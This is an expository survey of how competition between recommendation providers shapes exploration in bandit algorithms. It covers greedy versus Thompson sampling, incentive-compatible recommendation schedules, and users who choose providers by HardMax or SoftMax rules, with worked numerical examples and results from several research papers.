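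The dominance is weak because other algorithms sometimes do equally well. Against a rival that uses Thompson sampling in the two-option example, the BIC schedule also wins every user, since 0.5 is greater than 0.475.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices such that neither provider can gain by changing only its own. The only equilibrium is for both providers to choose the greedy algorithm, even if they may pick their algorithm at random and then announce it. Either provider can secure half the market on average by copying its rival's strategy, so each gets exactly half in any equilibrium. If one provider sometimes used a non-greedy algorithm, its rival could get more than half by always being greedy, so the rival would gain by switching.

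In equilibrium the two offers are always identical, so every user tosses a coin and each provider learns from only half of the users. In the two-option example, this slows both of them down:

| Expected reward | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy provider | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Two greedy providers | 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.544 | 0.572 | 0.592 | 0.625 |
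| Two providers, both with the BIC schedule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.563 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Competition therefore harms users here both by splitting the data and by discouraging exploration. Aridor and colleagues point out that a monopolist who cared about users' welfare would pick the best algorithm and learn from all users. A monopolist who cared only about market share would have no reason to prefer one algorithm over another.

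Users would prefer the outcome in the last row, and each provider would still get half the market. That outcome isn't stable, because either provider could switch to greedy and take every user from user 2 on. The providers also have little reason to agree on it, because the greedy equilibrium already gives each of them half.

How much users lose in the equilibrium depends on the problem. The greedy algorithm often gets stuck permanently on a worse option, but in some problems users' losses shrink over time. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* gives the example of two options whose average rewards add up to a known total. Each result for one option also gives evidence about the other, so the greedy algorithm succeeds without exploring.

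Aridor and colleagues also consider providers that earn more from users who get higher rewards, and state that the equilibrium result carries over. The theorem about users does carry over, since users do not care what providers earn, but weak dominance does not seem to. Against Thompson sampling in the two-option example, a greedy provider and a provider with the BIC schedule would each win every user, but the BIC provider would earn more because its users end up with 0.7 instead of 0.625.

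### When ties favour one provider

So far, users who are indifferent between the providers have tossed a fair coin. If they always pick provider 1 instead, perhaps out of habit, provider 1 can win every user without learning anything, by serving each of them the option with the highest prior mean. Without data, no algorithm can give user 1 a higher expected reward than that, so user 1 picks provider 1. Provider 2 still has no data when user 2 arrives, and the same reasoning applies to every later user.

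In the two-option example, everyone would get A and expect 0.5, which is 0.2 less than the best option offers on average. Even an unlucky greedy provider does better. But provider 1 does not have to ignore its results. It could run the BIC schedule, raise its users' expected reward to 0.7 and still win every user, so market share gives it no reason to prefer either course.

A slight bias has nearly the same effect. Suppose both providers are greedy and indifferent users pick provider 1 with 51% probability. User 2 then expects 0.51275 from provider 1 and 0.51225 from provider 2, because provider 1 is slightly more likely to have served user 1. Everyone from user 2 on picks provider 1.

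Let n₀ now be the first step at which greedy could serve anything other than the prior favourite. Aridor and colleagues prove that the favoured provider gets every user from number n₀ on, against any rival, as long as it behaves greedily for its first n₀ users and its expected reward never falls after that. In the two-option example, n₀ is 2, so the favoured provider could serve its first two users greedily and send the third to B if B was still untried. Its users would expect 0.5, 0.525, 0.55 and then 0.7, and nobody from user 2 on would leave. With a fair coin, a provider that did the same against a greedy rival would lose everybody at user 3.

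### Commitment and reacting to the rival

Neither provider can adjust its algorithm once the game has started. Reacting to a rival's secret algorithm would be difficult in practice, and Aridor and colleagues point out that a provider's market share also changes for reasons unrelated to the competition, so an algorithm that responded to it might overreact. They suggest that a company could use signals like market share as a rough guide when deciding how to explore, and they expect real choices of algorithm to reflect the game only crudely.

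The provider with the BIC schedule would still lose user 3 if it noticed after user 2 that it was behind and publicly switched to greedy. It would offer user 3 ½ × 0.525 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5125, less than its competitor's 0.575.

A greedy provider that knew it had won could try B on a user when A was worth 0.6. It would still offer that user 0.55 on average, compared with the rival's 0.5, so it would keep everyone and soon be offering 0.7. The loss to users in the duel therefore depends on the winner not knowing, or not caring, that it has won. But in equilibrium both providers are greedy and neither is ahead, so neither can safely explore first.

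Commitment also matters because users act on what they believe the algorithm to be. Aridor and colleagues note that their results still hold if all users share the same mistaken beliefs, with those beliefs in place of the facts. A provider that everyone believes to be greedy would then keep its users even if it secretly explored, because nobody sees the results that would reveal it. In this model, a provider loses the market when users know that it explores. A real company might well hope to explore unnoticed, and the theorem doesn't cover that case unless users can judge a provider by its results.

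### Users without performance signals

Users in the model see no reviews, market shares or results. Aridor and colleagues assume this to keep the theory tractable, but it also affects the result. Suppose users in the duel could see how many people had chosen each provider, but still no rewards. If user 1 chose the greedy provider, user 2 would expect 0.525 there and 0.5 at the other, and would follow. If user 1 chose the provider with the BIC schedule, user 2 would expect 0.5 from both and toss another coin. If user 2 also chose that provider, user 3 would expect 0.6 there and 0.5 at the greedy provider, and everyone from then on would choose the provider that explores. So the exploring provider, which is certain to lose when market shares are hidden, would win the market with probability ¼, and users would then reach 0.7.

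Letting users see rewards as well does not necessarily encourage exploration. In *The Perils of Exploration under Competition*, Aridor, Liu and colleagues (2019) simulated users who choose providers by reputation and found that two competing providers still tend to do best with the greedy algorithm.

### Users who come only once

Each user visits once and cares only about that visit, so nobody tries to game a provider's learning algorithm. Aridor and colleagues consider this typical in practice.

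Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, accept the assumption and interpret the greedy equilibrium as a success of competition. They argue that myopic users want the best result now and that competition forces providers to deliver it, even though this causes regret in the long run.

This reading is convincing for user 2 of the duel but less so for user 1,000, who is just as myopic yet would have liked earlier users to try B. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, all users are present from the first round, so nobody arrives later to benefit from the results, and a fully myopic user cares only about the option the provider picks before it has any data. When users arrive in sequence, each can get the best offer available while the offers stay worse than they could have been.

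The all-or-nothing result depends largely on users never returning. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, compare the duopoly game directly with their own model, in which two providers choose algorithms as equilibrium strategies and a single long-lived user can switch between them at any moment. Competition still pushes the providers towards exploitation, but they keep exploring to some extent, and pure exploitation is optimal only when the user is fully myopic.

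### Providers that learn only from their own users

The sudden-death lemma assumes that a provider without users learns nothing. Jagadeesan and colleagues observe that this assumption can fail in web search, where systems can query each other and build something like a shared pool of data.

Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, analyse this kind of *probing* in a model with several providers and varied users. A user follows a fixed personal preference with probability τ and otherwise goes to the provider whose predictions suit them best. Each provider trains only on its own users. When τ is at least one half, a provider can end up with a model that fits its own users but does arbitrarily badly on the whole population, even though a model that serves everyone well exists. Narang and colleagues call this the "overspecialization trap". Providers can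 limit the damage by also training on their rivals' outputs, if the rivals they probe are good enough sources, such as a known market leader.

Probing would let a provider that had lost all its users in the duopoly game keep learning, but it would not produce more exploration. If two providers have the same data, no algorithm can offer the next user more than greedy does, so HardMax users would still never prefer the provider that explores. And if A is worth 0.6 and both providers are greedy, neither has ever tried B, so they can't learn anything about B from each other.

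## Incentive-compatible recommendations when users have another source of advice

The Bayesian incentive-compatibility (BIC) condition requires only that users do at least as well as they would on their own, so a provider using a BIC schedule loses nearly all its users to a greedy rival.

### What a recommendation has to beat

With two options, the BIC condition comes down to one comparison of averages. Slivkins shows that users who would follow a recommendation of the less promising option, B, would always follow a recommendation of A as well, so only B needs checking. Users follow a recommendation of B if the switches from A to B that the provider recommends pay off on average. This is the same as

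expected reward from the provider ≥ prior mean of A.

For a user who can go to a rival, the condition becomes

expected reward from the provider ≥ expected reward from the rival.

If the rival has no data, it can offer at most the prior mean of A, and the two conditions are the same. Once a greedy rival has data, it offers at least that much and usually more, because it could always ignore the data.

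In the two-option example, user 2 of the BIC schedule expects 0.525 − 0.075q, where q is again the probability of a trial of B when A is worth 0.6. If indifferent users stay, the largest possible q depends on where else they could go:

| The user's alternative | Expected reward there | Largest q |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing alone | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Greedy rival with an 80% chance of having served one user, otherwise none | 0.52 | 1/15 |
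| Greedy rival that has served one user | 0.525 | 0 |
| Greedy rival that has served two or more users | 0.625 | none (the user leaves even if q is 0) |

Knowing A's value raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.525, and the BIC condition lets the provider give up all of that 0.025 gain to run trials. A rival with the same result can instead pass the full gain on to the user. The expected reward a provider gives up for trials therefore can't exceed its advantage over the user's next-best source of advice.

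With three or more options, a provider can offer users a higher expected reward than its rival and still fail the BIC condition. Suppose everyone knows that a third option, C, is worth 0.1. A provider that already knows A and B sends one user in twenty to C because it earns a commission on C. Its users expect 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67, which is more than the 0.625 at a greedy rival, but anyone told to take C would refuse. If users can both refuse and leave, the provider has to meet both conditions.

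Jagadeesan and colleagues remark that Kremer, Mansour and Perry showed BIC is enough to guarantee that users stay on a platform. This is true in Kremer, Mansour and Perry's model, where users who leave the platform must choose unaided. Even there, user 2 of the BIC schedule expects exactly the 0.5 that A offers anyway, so the effort of opening an app could deter them. BIC no longer guarantees that users stay when there is a rival. Jagadeesan and colleagues do not rely on the remark, since users in their own model compare two platforms by expected reward.

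### Users who already know what A is worth

A provider can also lose its ability to explore without losing any users. Suppose everyone hears from friends or a review site that A turned out to be worth 0.6. Users then know that a recommendation of B can only be a trial, as they do when everyone knows A's value from the start, so they all refuse it. If A turned out to be worth 0.4, they would switch to B without any advice. Users therefore choose greedily whatever the provider recommends, and their long-run expected reward is 0.625 instead of 0.7.

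A rival can leak this information through its recommendations, even if it publishes no results. A greedy rival that has served one user recommends A if A is worth 0.6 and B if A is worth 0.4, so anyone who sees its recommendation learns A's value. This cannot happen in the duopoly game of Aridor and colleagues, where users pick a provider before seeing any recommendation, but in practice people often check two sites.

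If only some users are informed, the provider can still explore. Suppose each user privately knows all past results with a fixed probability, and the provider can't tell who does. It treats user 2 as in the BIC schedule and then recommends B to everyone until somebody tries it. Uninformed users still do better on average by following. If A is worth 0.6, informed users ignore the recommendation, and the chance that B is still untried falls as follows:

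| Share of informed users | After 3 users | After 10 users | After 50 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 42% | 0.3% | about 0% |
| Nine in ten | 87% | 42% | 0.6% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Informed users slow exploration down, but here it stops only if everyone is informed.

Even when everyone is informed, the provider can explore if users are unsure of their place in line. Ramalingam and colleagues rely on this kind of uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that A is worth 0.6, but each of four users has no idea where they are in line. The provider sends the first to B and the others to whichever option is better. For someone who hears "B", the weighted sum is ¼ × (−0.15) + ¾ × ½ × 0.3 = 0.075. This is positive, so they follow the recommendation.

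### Users who take any undominated option

In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (July 2026), Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro study outside information in general. In the standard BIC model, the provider knows everything its users know and more, which they call one-sided information asymmetry. With two-sided asymmetry, users also know something the provider doesn't. For example, a driver who has heard a traffic report on the radio may ignore a navigation app's suggestion.

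In their main example, option 1 is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. Option 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. One try reveals an option's value. The first user takes option 1, whose mean is 0.5. What the provider can do next depends on what users know:

- If users know only the prior, the provider recommends option 2 to the second user whenever option 1 turned out to be worth less than 0.799. On average, option 1 is then worth 0.3995, just under option 2's 0.4, so the user follows. By the third user the provider has seen both options.
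- If half the users see all past results and the provider knows which half, it gives informed users whatever looks best and runs the same schedule on the rest.
- If half the users see all past results and the provider doesn't know which half, it can never recommend option 2 as a trial in a way that every user would accept. A provider that insists on such acceptance is greedy. It gets stuck on option 1 when option 2 is better with probability 0.6 × 0.4, at an average loss of 0.3, which comes to 0.072 per visit.

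Chakarov and colleagues therefore stop requiring users to obey. They assume only that no user takes a *dominated* option, meaning one for which some other option is at least as good in every scenario consistent with what the user knows and strictly better in at least one. The scenarios differ in their priors and in how earlier users behaved. Users can take any undominated option and break ties as they like, and the provider can send any message, including one that recommends nothing.

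Under this assumption, exploration succeeds in the third case. The provider keeps recommending option 2 with some probability until an uninformed user accepts. It still sends ordinary recommendations, and the only change is that it tolerates refusals. So incentive-compatible recommendations fail here in large part because of a demanding definition, which requires the same recommendation to suit both informed and uninformed users.

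Other messages can be more elaborate. Suppose option 1 is worth exactly 0.5 and option 2 is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, so both have a mean of 0.5. The first user may pick either, and later users have no basis for estimating the odds of each choice. If the first user picks option 2, the provider tells the second user its value. If the first user picks option 1, the provider sends the second user a random number between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the second user sees 0.8. This is either option 2's true value or a random number, in which case option 2 still has a mean of 0.5. Option 2 is better than option 1 in the first case and equally good on average in the second, so the user takes it.

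Chakarov and colleagues prove that without outside information, a provider whose users obey incentive-compatible recommendations can always do at least as well as one whose users take any undominated option. With outside information, either assumption can be the more favourable one. Their examples show whether a provider can keep regret growing more slowly than the number of users:

| What users know | Users obey, and every recommendation must suit every user | Users take any undominated option |
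|---|---|---|
| One shared prior, with tied options | Yes | Yes |
| One shared prior, and half privately see all past results | No | Yes |
| One shared prior, and all see all past results | No | No |
| Two possible priors, three options | Yes | No |

In the last example, one of options 1 and 2 is worth 0 and the other is worth 0.5, but users don't know which. Option 3 is worth 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability. Always taking option 3 is undominated, because either of the other options might be worth 0. Users may stay with option 3 even when it is worth only 0.25, and no message is certain to make them switch. If users obeyed, they would try option 1 once, and the provider would then know what every option is worth.

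Small amounts of inertia can also prevent exploration. Suppose users don't switch for an expected gain of 0.1 or less. Option 1 is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and option 2 is worth 0.45 or 0.525 with equal probability. Their means are 0.5 and 0.4875, so users may take option 2 forever, and half the time they miss an option worth 1.

These results come from particular examples. Chakarov and colleagues leave open which kinds of outside information allow exploration in general, as well as the cases of noisy rewards and returning users. Their model has a single provider, which wants to maximize users' total reward. Users can ignore it but cannot take their data to a rival.

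### Users who see each other's choices, or differ in taste

Users can learn a lot from other people's choices even without seeing the results. Under the BIC schedule, user 2 takes A only if A is worth 0.6. If user 3 sees user 2 take A and is then told to take B, user 3 knows that this is a trial and refuses. Each later user who sees the previous user's choice refuses for the same reason. If A is worth 0.6, there is a 2/3 probability that nobody ever tries B. *Economic Recommendation Systems* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2015) found that the early BIC schemes fail even if each user sees only the previous user's choice, and *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018) repeats the point.

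Bahar and co-authors also worked out how much users can see of each other's choices while a better scheme still works. With N users and two options, exploration can succeed if at most N^β users have more than N^α friends whose choices they see, where 2α + β < 1. For a million users, this roughly allows everyone to have a little under 1,000 friends, or most people to have about 30 friends and several hundred people to have any number. These figures are only indicative because the theorem concerns growth rates. Beyond the bound, there are networks in which no BIC scheme works.

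Users may also know their own tastes when the provider doesn't. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*. There are two equally common types of user. A safe option gives 3 to one type and 2 to the other, but nobody knows which type gets which. A risky option gives 4 to the type that gets 3 from the safe option, and 0 to the other. The risky option averages 2 and the safe one 2.5, so everyone starts with the safe option. If the provider can see users' types, it learns from one result who should switch. If it can't, it sees 3 half the time and 2 half the time whichever type gets 3, so it learns nothing and can never get anyone to try the risky option. The paper concludes that having more types of user helps exploration when the provider sees the types, and can hurt it when it doesn't.

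### Guaranteeing each user the default option

Even users with no better source of advice have reason to complain about the BIC schedule, because the provider knowingly sends some of them to the option that looks worse. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, worry that users would see this as a betrayal of trust. They ask how much a provider can explore if it must guarantee each user, given everything the provider knows, at least the expected reward of their default (the option they would have picked alone).

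A provider can offer users one of three guarantees. The strictest allows only the greedy algorithm. A looser one allows any option whose expected value is at least the default's. The loosest lets the provider draw the recommendation by lottery, as long as the lottery's expected value is at least the default's, so a user can end up with an option that looks worse than the default.

For example, suppose option 1 is worth a whole number from 0 to 30, option 2 from 0 to 20 and option 3 from 0 to 10, with each number equally likely. The means are 15, 10 and 5, so option 1 is the default and the first user takes it.

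- If it is worth more than 10 (probability 65%), the provider can never try anything else.
- If it is worth 5 or less (19%), the provider can try both of the others.
- If it is worth 6 to 10 (16%), the provider can try option 2, but it can include option 3 only in a lottery. If option 1 is worth 8, the provider can send a user to option 2 with probability 0.6 and to option 3 with probability 0.4, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

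When a provider discovers a better option, it can use the gain to have users try others. If option 1 is worth 8, option 2 turns out to be worth 9, and option 3 has an expected value of 5, the provider can send each user to option 3 with probability 1/4 until somebody tries it. Each user then expects ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 5 = 8, the same as from option 1.

In the two-option example, the guarantee rules out every trial that BIC allows. When A is worth 0.6, any chance of recommending B lowers the average reward below 0.6, so the provider can only use the greedy policy. In some other examples, even the lottery guarantee cuts the long-run reward by a factor of about 0.63H, where H is the highest possible reward and there are about as many options as reward levels. If rewards run from 0 to 10, that factor is about six. But if the rewards of all options are spread evenly over the same range and the default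 starts out only slightly better, the provider still gets at least 7/8 of the best possible reward.

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues also combine the lottery guarantee with BIC by hiding lotteries in blocks of ordinary recommendations. Until the provider finds something better than the default, it recommends the default to every user in a block who doesn't get a lottery. It saves promising untested options for later lotteries, where it needs them to balance weaker ones.

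The guarantee does little for market share. In the example where option 2 is worth 9, users expect 8 on average until someone tries option 3, but a greedy rival with the same data would offer them 9.

### Market share in the BIC literature

Most of the literature on BIC exploration leaves out market share. Slivkins describes the provider as benign, often a for-profit company but with a goal that is typically "well-aligned with the social welfare". In *Bayesian Exploration*, Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues (2016) let several users arrive at once and affect each other's rewards, but they still assume a provider that steers users towards a socially optimal balance. Slivkins's overview of extensions covers providers whose interests differ from their users', users with different tastes, and leaks of information between users, but does not mention rival providers.

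Research on competition does not include the BIC condition. Aridor and colleagues describe incentivized exploration as a monopolist's problem, separate from their own subject. A search of computer science preprints up to late 2026 found no paper that combines BIC recommendations with several competing providers, but it did not cover economics journals, so such a model may exist.

Combining the two would change little for HardMax users. Greedy recommendations are always BIC because they recommend the best option given the provider's data, so both providers could still choose greedy, and the BIC requirement would only rule out some of the alternatives. Combining them could matter more when some users choose a provider at random, because a provider that gained from exploring would also have to persuade its users to follow its recommendations.

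## Two providers and users who sometimes choose the worse one

Under HardMax, a provider that falls behind gets no more data and can never recover, which is why the greedy algorithm wins. In practice, providers rarely lose all their users. Some people have never heard of the better site, some are curious about the other one, and some don't care enough to compare. Even a few such users give the provider that is behind data to learn from, and Aridor and colleagues show that a provider that explores can then beat a greedy one.

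### Users who choose without comparing

In HardMax with random users, each user picks the provider with the lower expected reward with a fixed probability e₀, between 0 and ½, and otherwise picks the other provider. Equivalently, a fraction 2e₀ of users choose by a fair coin toss and the rest behave as under HardMax. With e₀ = 0.1, a fifth of users choose at random, and the provider with the higher expected reward gets 90% of all users. Nothing else in the duopoly game changes. Users may differ in how often they choose at random, as long as each picks the worse provider with probability at least e₀.

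*Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (2024) uses the same rule to model services that train only on their own users' data. It explains that people might choose at random because they lack the information to compare services or don't care much which one they use.

This only works if the random users are spread over both providers. In Narang and colleagues' model, users who don't compare instead follow a personal preference that the providers cannot influence. If nearly all of those users prefer an established provider out of habit, a newcomer's e₀ is close to zero, and it is in much the same position as under HardMax.

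### The two-option example with random users

In the two-option example, a provider that uses Thompson sampling never gets a single user from a greedy rival under HardMax. Now let e₀ be 0.1. Thompson sampling's loss per user (its BIR) starts at 0.225 and halves with each user it serves. While it is behind, each arriving user has a one-in-ten chance of going there, so its expected loss shrinks by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95 per arrival. User t therefore expects

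0.7 − 0.225 × 0.95^(t−1)

from Thompson sampling. This passes the greedy provider's 0.625 at user 23.

| Expected reward | User 1 | User 3 | User 10 | User 22 | User 23 | User 24 | User 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy provider | 0.5 | 0.606 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.475 | 0.497 | 0.558 | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.660 | 0.699 |

From user 23 on, Thompson sampling gets nine users in ten. It now learns nine times as fast as before, so its offer jumps between users 23 and 30. On average, it wins about 882 of 1,000 users.

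When user 23 arrives, the exploring provider has served only 2.2 users on average, and there is a 10% chance that it has served nobody and offers no more than it did at the start. User 23 cannot tell whether this has happened, so they decide based on the average.

The BIC schedule, which users have no reason to refuse, also overtakes the greedy provider at user 23. It learns a little more slowly at first but runs no trial on its first user. In this example, a provider that has to persuade users to accept its recommendations does about as well against a greedy rival as one that can assign them.

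### When a better algorithm is sure to win

Aridor and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Provider 1 *BIR-dominates* provider 2 if, for every n from some number n₀ on,

BIR₁(e₀n/2) < ½ × BIR₂(n).

So provider 1 must lose less than half as much per user as provider 2, even when it has served only e₀n/2 users and provider 2 has served n. If this holds, every user after a learning phase of fixed length chooses provider 1 with probability 1 − e₀. No provider can get a larger share under this rule, because this share already includes every user who compares and half of those who don't.

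The proof follows what happened in the example. After t users, provider 1 has served at least e₀t of them on average. The probability that it has served fewer than half that many is at most e^(−e₀t/12). Otherwise BIR-dominance applies and provider 1's loss is less than half of provider 2's. Averaging over both cases, provider 1's lead in expected reward is at least

½ × BIR₂(t) − e^(−e₀t/12),

and this is positive once t is large enough.

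The theorem needs three further assumptions.

- Both algorithms are Bayesian-monotone. Otherwise a provider with more data than the condition requires might be worse, and a rival with less data might be better.
- Neither algorithm depends on the total number of users. Many standard algorithms are tuned to that number, and a slightly different version of the theorem covers them.
- Provider 2's loss must not shrink too fast. It has to stay above 4e^(−e₀n/12), or the small chance that provider 1 has been starved of users could outweigh provider 2's remaining loss.

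The guarantee is very conservative. In the example, the last assumption holds only from user 478 on, so the theorem does not guarantee a win until then, but the win comes at user 23.

Gaps between whole classes of algorithms are usually large enough for BIR-dominance. Thompson sampling's BIR falls like n^(−1/2), while that of epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε falls like n^(−1/3). Setting all constants to 1 and ignoring logarithms, the condition becomes

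(2/e₀)^(1/2) × n^(−1/6) < ½, or n > 64 × (2/e₀)³.

For e₀ = 0.1 this is about 512,000 users, and for e₀ = 0.01 it is 512 million. A rough estimate of the real crossing point is much lower. With e₀ = 0.1, a faster learner that starts out behind gets only a tenth of users. After t users its loss is about (0.1t)^(−1/2) and its rival's is about (0.9t)^(−1/3), which are equal at t = 810. With e₀ = 0.01 the same estimate gives nearly a million users. In both calculations, one-tenth as many random users makes the learning phase about a thousand times as long. A provider that would eventually win might run out of money first, which the model does not allow for.

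The theorem also applies when providers have to pick from a fixed list of algorithms. If one algorithm on the list BIR-dominates all the others and there are enough users, both providers choose it in the only equilibrium. Aridor and colleagues consider a fixed list fairly realistic, because companies tend to choose between a few types of algorithm and not between small variations on one. They make no prediction when several algorithms are good and none dominates.

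### Beating an algorithm by diluting it

The results are less encouraging if providers can choose any algorithm. Aridor and colleagues show how to modify any Bayesian-monotone algorithm other than greedy so that it learns more slowly but beats the original. This *greedy modification* behaves greedily for as long as the original does. After that, for each user, it runs the original algorithm with probability 1 − p and picks whatever looks best on the data so far with probability p. It discards the results of those greedy choices to simplify the analysis.

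The modified version offers slightly more to the first user for whom the two differ, because some of that user's chance of a trial turns into a greedy choice. Users who compare therefore go to the modified provider. The original algorithm, running inside it, then receives data from each new user with probability (1 − e₀)(1 − p). At the rival, which runs the original undiluted, the corresponding probability is only e₀. So if

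(1 − e₀)(1 − p) > e₀,

the copy inside the modified provider learns faster than the undiluted original, and the modified provider stays ahead for good. The condition can also be written p < (1 − 2e₀)/(1 − e₀). With e₀ = 0.1, a provider could make up to 8/9 of its choices greedy and still win. With e₀ = 0.25 the limit is 2/3.

Take Thompson sampling against a version that makes half its choices greedily, in the two-option example with e₀ = 0.1.

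| Expected reward | User 1 | User 5 | User 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, no rival | 0.475 | 0.686 | 0.700 |
| Half-greedy version, no rival | 0.488 | 0.636 | 0.685 |
| Thompson sampling, competing with the half-greedy version | 0.475 | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| Half-greedy version, competing with Thompson sampling | 0.488 | 0.627 | 0.680 |

The half-greedy version is worse from the second user on when it has no rival, but it wins 900 of 1,000 users in competition. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because BIR-dominance requires a much bigger gap than dilution creates.

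Whether dilution makes an algorithm worse in general depends on how good the greedy choices are. Greedy choices usually lose less than the original algorithm's choices, because none of them is a trial, but they produce no data. Mansour, Slivkins and Wu show that, for an algorithm whose BIR falls like n^(−γ), a small amount of dilution makes the algorithm worse if the greedy choice on the same data still loses more than a fraction 1 − γ of what the original loses. For γ = ½, that fraction is one half. When greedy choices are much better than that, the diluted version may be the better algorithm, and its winning would not be a problem.

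If every Bayesian-monotone algorithm is available, there is typically no equilibrium unless providers randomize between algorithms. Without randomizing, each provider must get exactly half the market in equilibrium, but if one uses any algorithm other than greedy, its rival could win more than half with a greedy modification of that algorithm. So both would have to be greedy. But when greedy's loss never falls below some constant, as is typical, Thompson sampling beats it given enough users. In the two-option example with 1,000 users, a provider that switched to Thompson sampling when both were greedy would increase its expected market share from 500 users to 882, and one that switched to the half-greedy version when both used Thompson sampling would go from 500 to 900. Providers could keep switching to versions closer to greedy until Thompson sampling beat the latest one again.

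Providers that pick their algorithms at random might still reach an equilibrium. Aridor and colleagues doubt that it would mean much, because each provider announces the algorithm it has drawn and its rival could then respond to that algorithm directly.

The failure of equilibrium depends on users noticing tiny differences between providers. When user 200 arrives, the half-greedy provider leads Thompson sampling by less than 0.00001, yet that provider still attracts every user who compares the two. Users who choose at random solve the starvation problem under HardMax, but users who compare still respond to these tiny differences.

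### Choices that change gradually

SoftMax removes the sensitivity because a user's chance of choosing a provider rises smoothly with that provider's lead. The chance is one half when the two providers are tied, and near a tie its slope lies between two positive constants, c₀ and c₀′. It never falls below some e₀ greater than 0, however far behind the provider is. The logit rule, which economists commonly use to describe people's choices between products, has this general shape. SoftMax can also arise from a mixture of people who each ignore differences below some personal threshold.

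The condition for a better algorithm to win is now much weaker. Provider 1 *weakly BIR-dominates* provider 2 if there are constants α and β between 0 and ½ such that, from some n on,

BIR₁((1 − β)n) < (1 − α) × BIR₂(n).

Weak dominance requires only that provider 1's loss be slightly smaller than provider 2's even with slightly fewer users, whereas BIR-dominance requires it to be less than half as large even with a small fraction of the users. For example, suppose their losses with n users are 0.8 × n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/2). With 10% fewer users, provider 1's loss is still only about 84% of provider 2's, so it weakly dominates. It doesn't BIR-dominate for any e₀, because both losses shrink at the same rate.

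An algorithm also weakly dominates many of its greedy modifications. If an algorithm has BIR n^(−1/2) and greedy choices lose about as much as its own choices, a half-greedy version loses about 1.41 times as much as the original. The original then weakly dominates the half-greedy version and wins in the long run, although the half-greedy version may still do better at the start.

The proof has two phases. At first, provider 1 may be far behind, but it always gets at least a fraction e₀ of users. Its loss tends to zero, so the amount by which it can trail provider 2 does too. A provider that trails slightly gets nearly half the users under SoftMax, but only a fraction e₀ under HardMax with random users.

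In the second phase, both providers receive close to half of all new users, and the early imbalance matters less and less. Eventually provider 1 has served at least 1 − β times as many users as provider 2. Weak dominance then makes it the better provider, and from some user t₀ on, each user chooses it with probability at least

½ + ¼ × c₀ × α × BIR₂(t).

The edge over one half is small, and it shrinks as provider 2 improves. A tighter bound would not prevent this, because when both providers' losses tend to zero, they become almost equally good, and users who respond smoothly split almost evenly.

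Suppose that near a tie, each 0.01 of lead in expected reward raises a provider's chance of being chosen by half a percentage point. If the providers' losses are n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/3) and the market splits almost evenly, the better provider leads by about 0.011 at the millionth user and has a 50.6% chance of attracting that user. Over the first million users, it attracts about 508,000. Under HardMax with random users and e₀ = 0.1, it would attract about 900,000.

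A provider keeps its edge over a rival that never learns. In the two-option example, Thompson sampling ends up 0.075 ahead of the greedy provider, and if users respond the same way as before, it gets 53.75% of them in the long run. The other 46.25% still go to the greedy provider, which may never try B.

Aridor and colleagues also show that under SoftMax, if providers choose from a fixed list of algorithms and one weakly dominates all the others, both choose it in equilibrium when there are enough users. The result requires the total loss of each algorithm on the list to grow without limit. The better provider may lose some users during the first phase, and it recovers them through an edge proportional to its rival's loss. If that loss added up to a finite amount, the edge might never make up for the bad start.

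### Too much competition, or too little

Aridor and colleagues arrange their models from most to least competitive:

| How users choose | When providers adopt the better algorithm |
|---|---|
| HardMax | Never (both choose greedy) |
| HardMax with random users | If it BIR-dominates the alternatives |
| SoftMax | If it weakly BIR-dominates them |
| Coin toss | No reason to (each provider gets half the market anyway) |

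Better algorithms do best when competition is moderate. Economists call this pattern an *inverted U*, and the idea that competition can be too weak or too strong for innovation goes back to Joseph Schumpeter in the 1940s.

The same shape appears within HardMax with random users as e₀ varies. Suppose both providers in the two-option example are greedy, so that each expects 500 of 1,000 users, and one of them switches to Thompson sampling:

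| e₀ | First user who prefers Thompson sampling | Users it wins | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | −500 |
| 0.001 | none of the 1,000 | 1 | −499 |
| 0.01 | 221 | 774 | +274 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 910 | +410 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 882 | +382 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 697 | +197 |
| 0.5 | makes no difference | 500 | 0 |

The exploring provider doesn't catch up in time if very few users choose at random. If very many do, being better wins it few users.

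The rising half of this second curve depends on how long the market lasts. For any fixed e₀ above zero, the learning phase takes a fixed number of users, so the loss from it becomes negligible as the market grows. The gain then approaches a fraction ½ − e₀ of all users, which is largest when e₀ is tiny. For a market of a million users, e₀ = 0.001 is better for the exploring provider than the larger values in the table. Only HardMax, which has no random users, remains bad in the long run.

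The first curve is higher where providers adopt smaller improvements in equilibrium. It peaks at SoftMax, but that is also where the better algorithm wins the fewest extra users. Adopting exploration is expensive, and Aridor and colleagues mention substantial costs for infrastructure and staff training. If these costs exceeded the value of 8,000 extra users in a million, a provider under SoftMax would keep its old algorithm, while one under HardMax with random users might still switch. The model leaves out these costs, and including them could move the peak.

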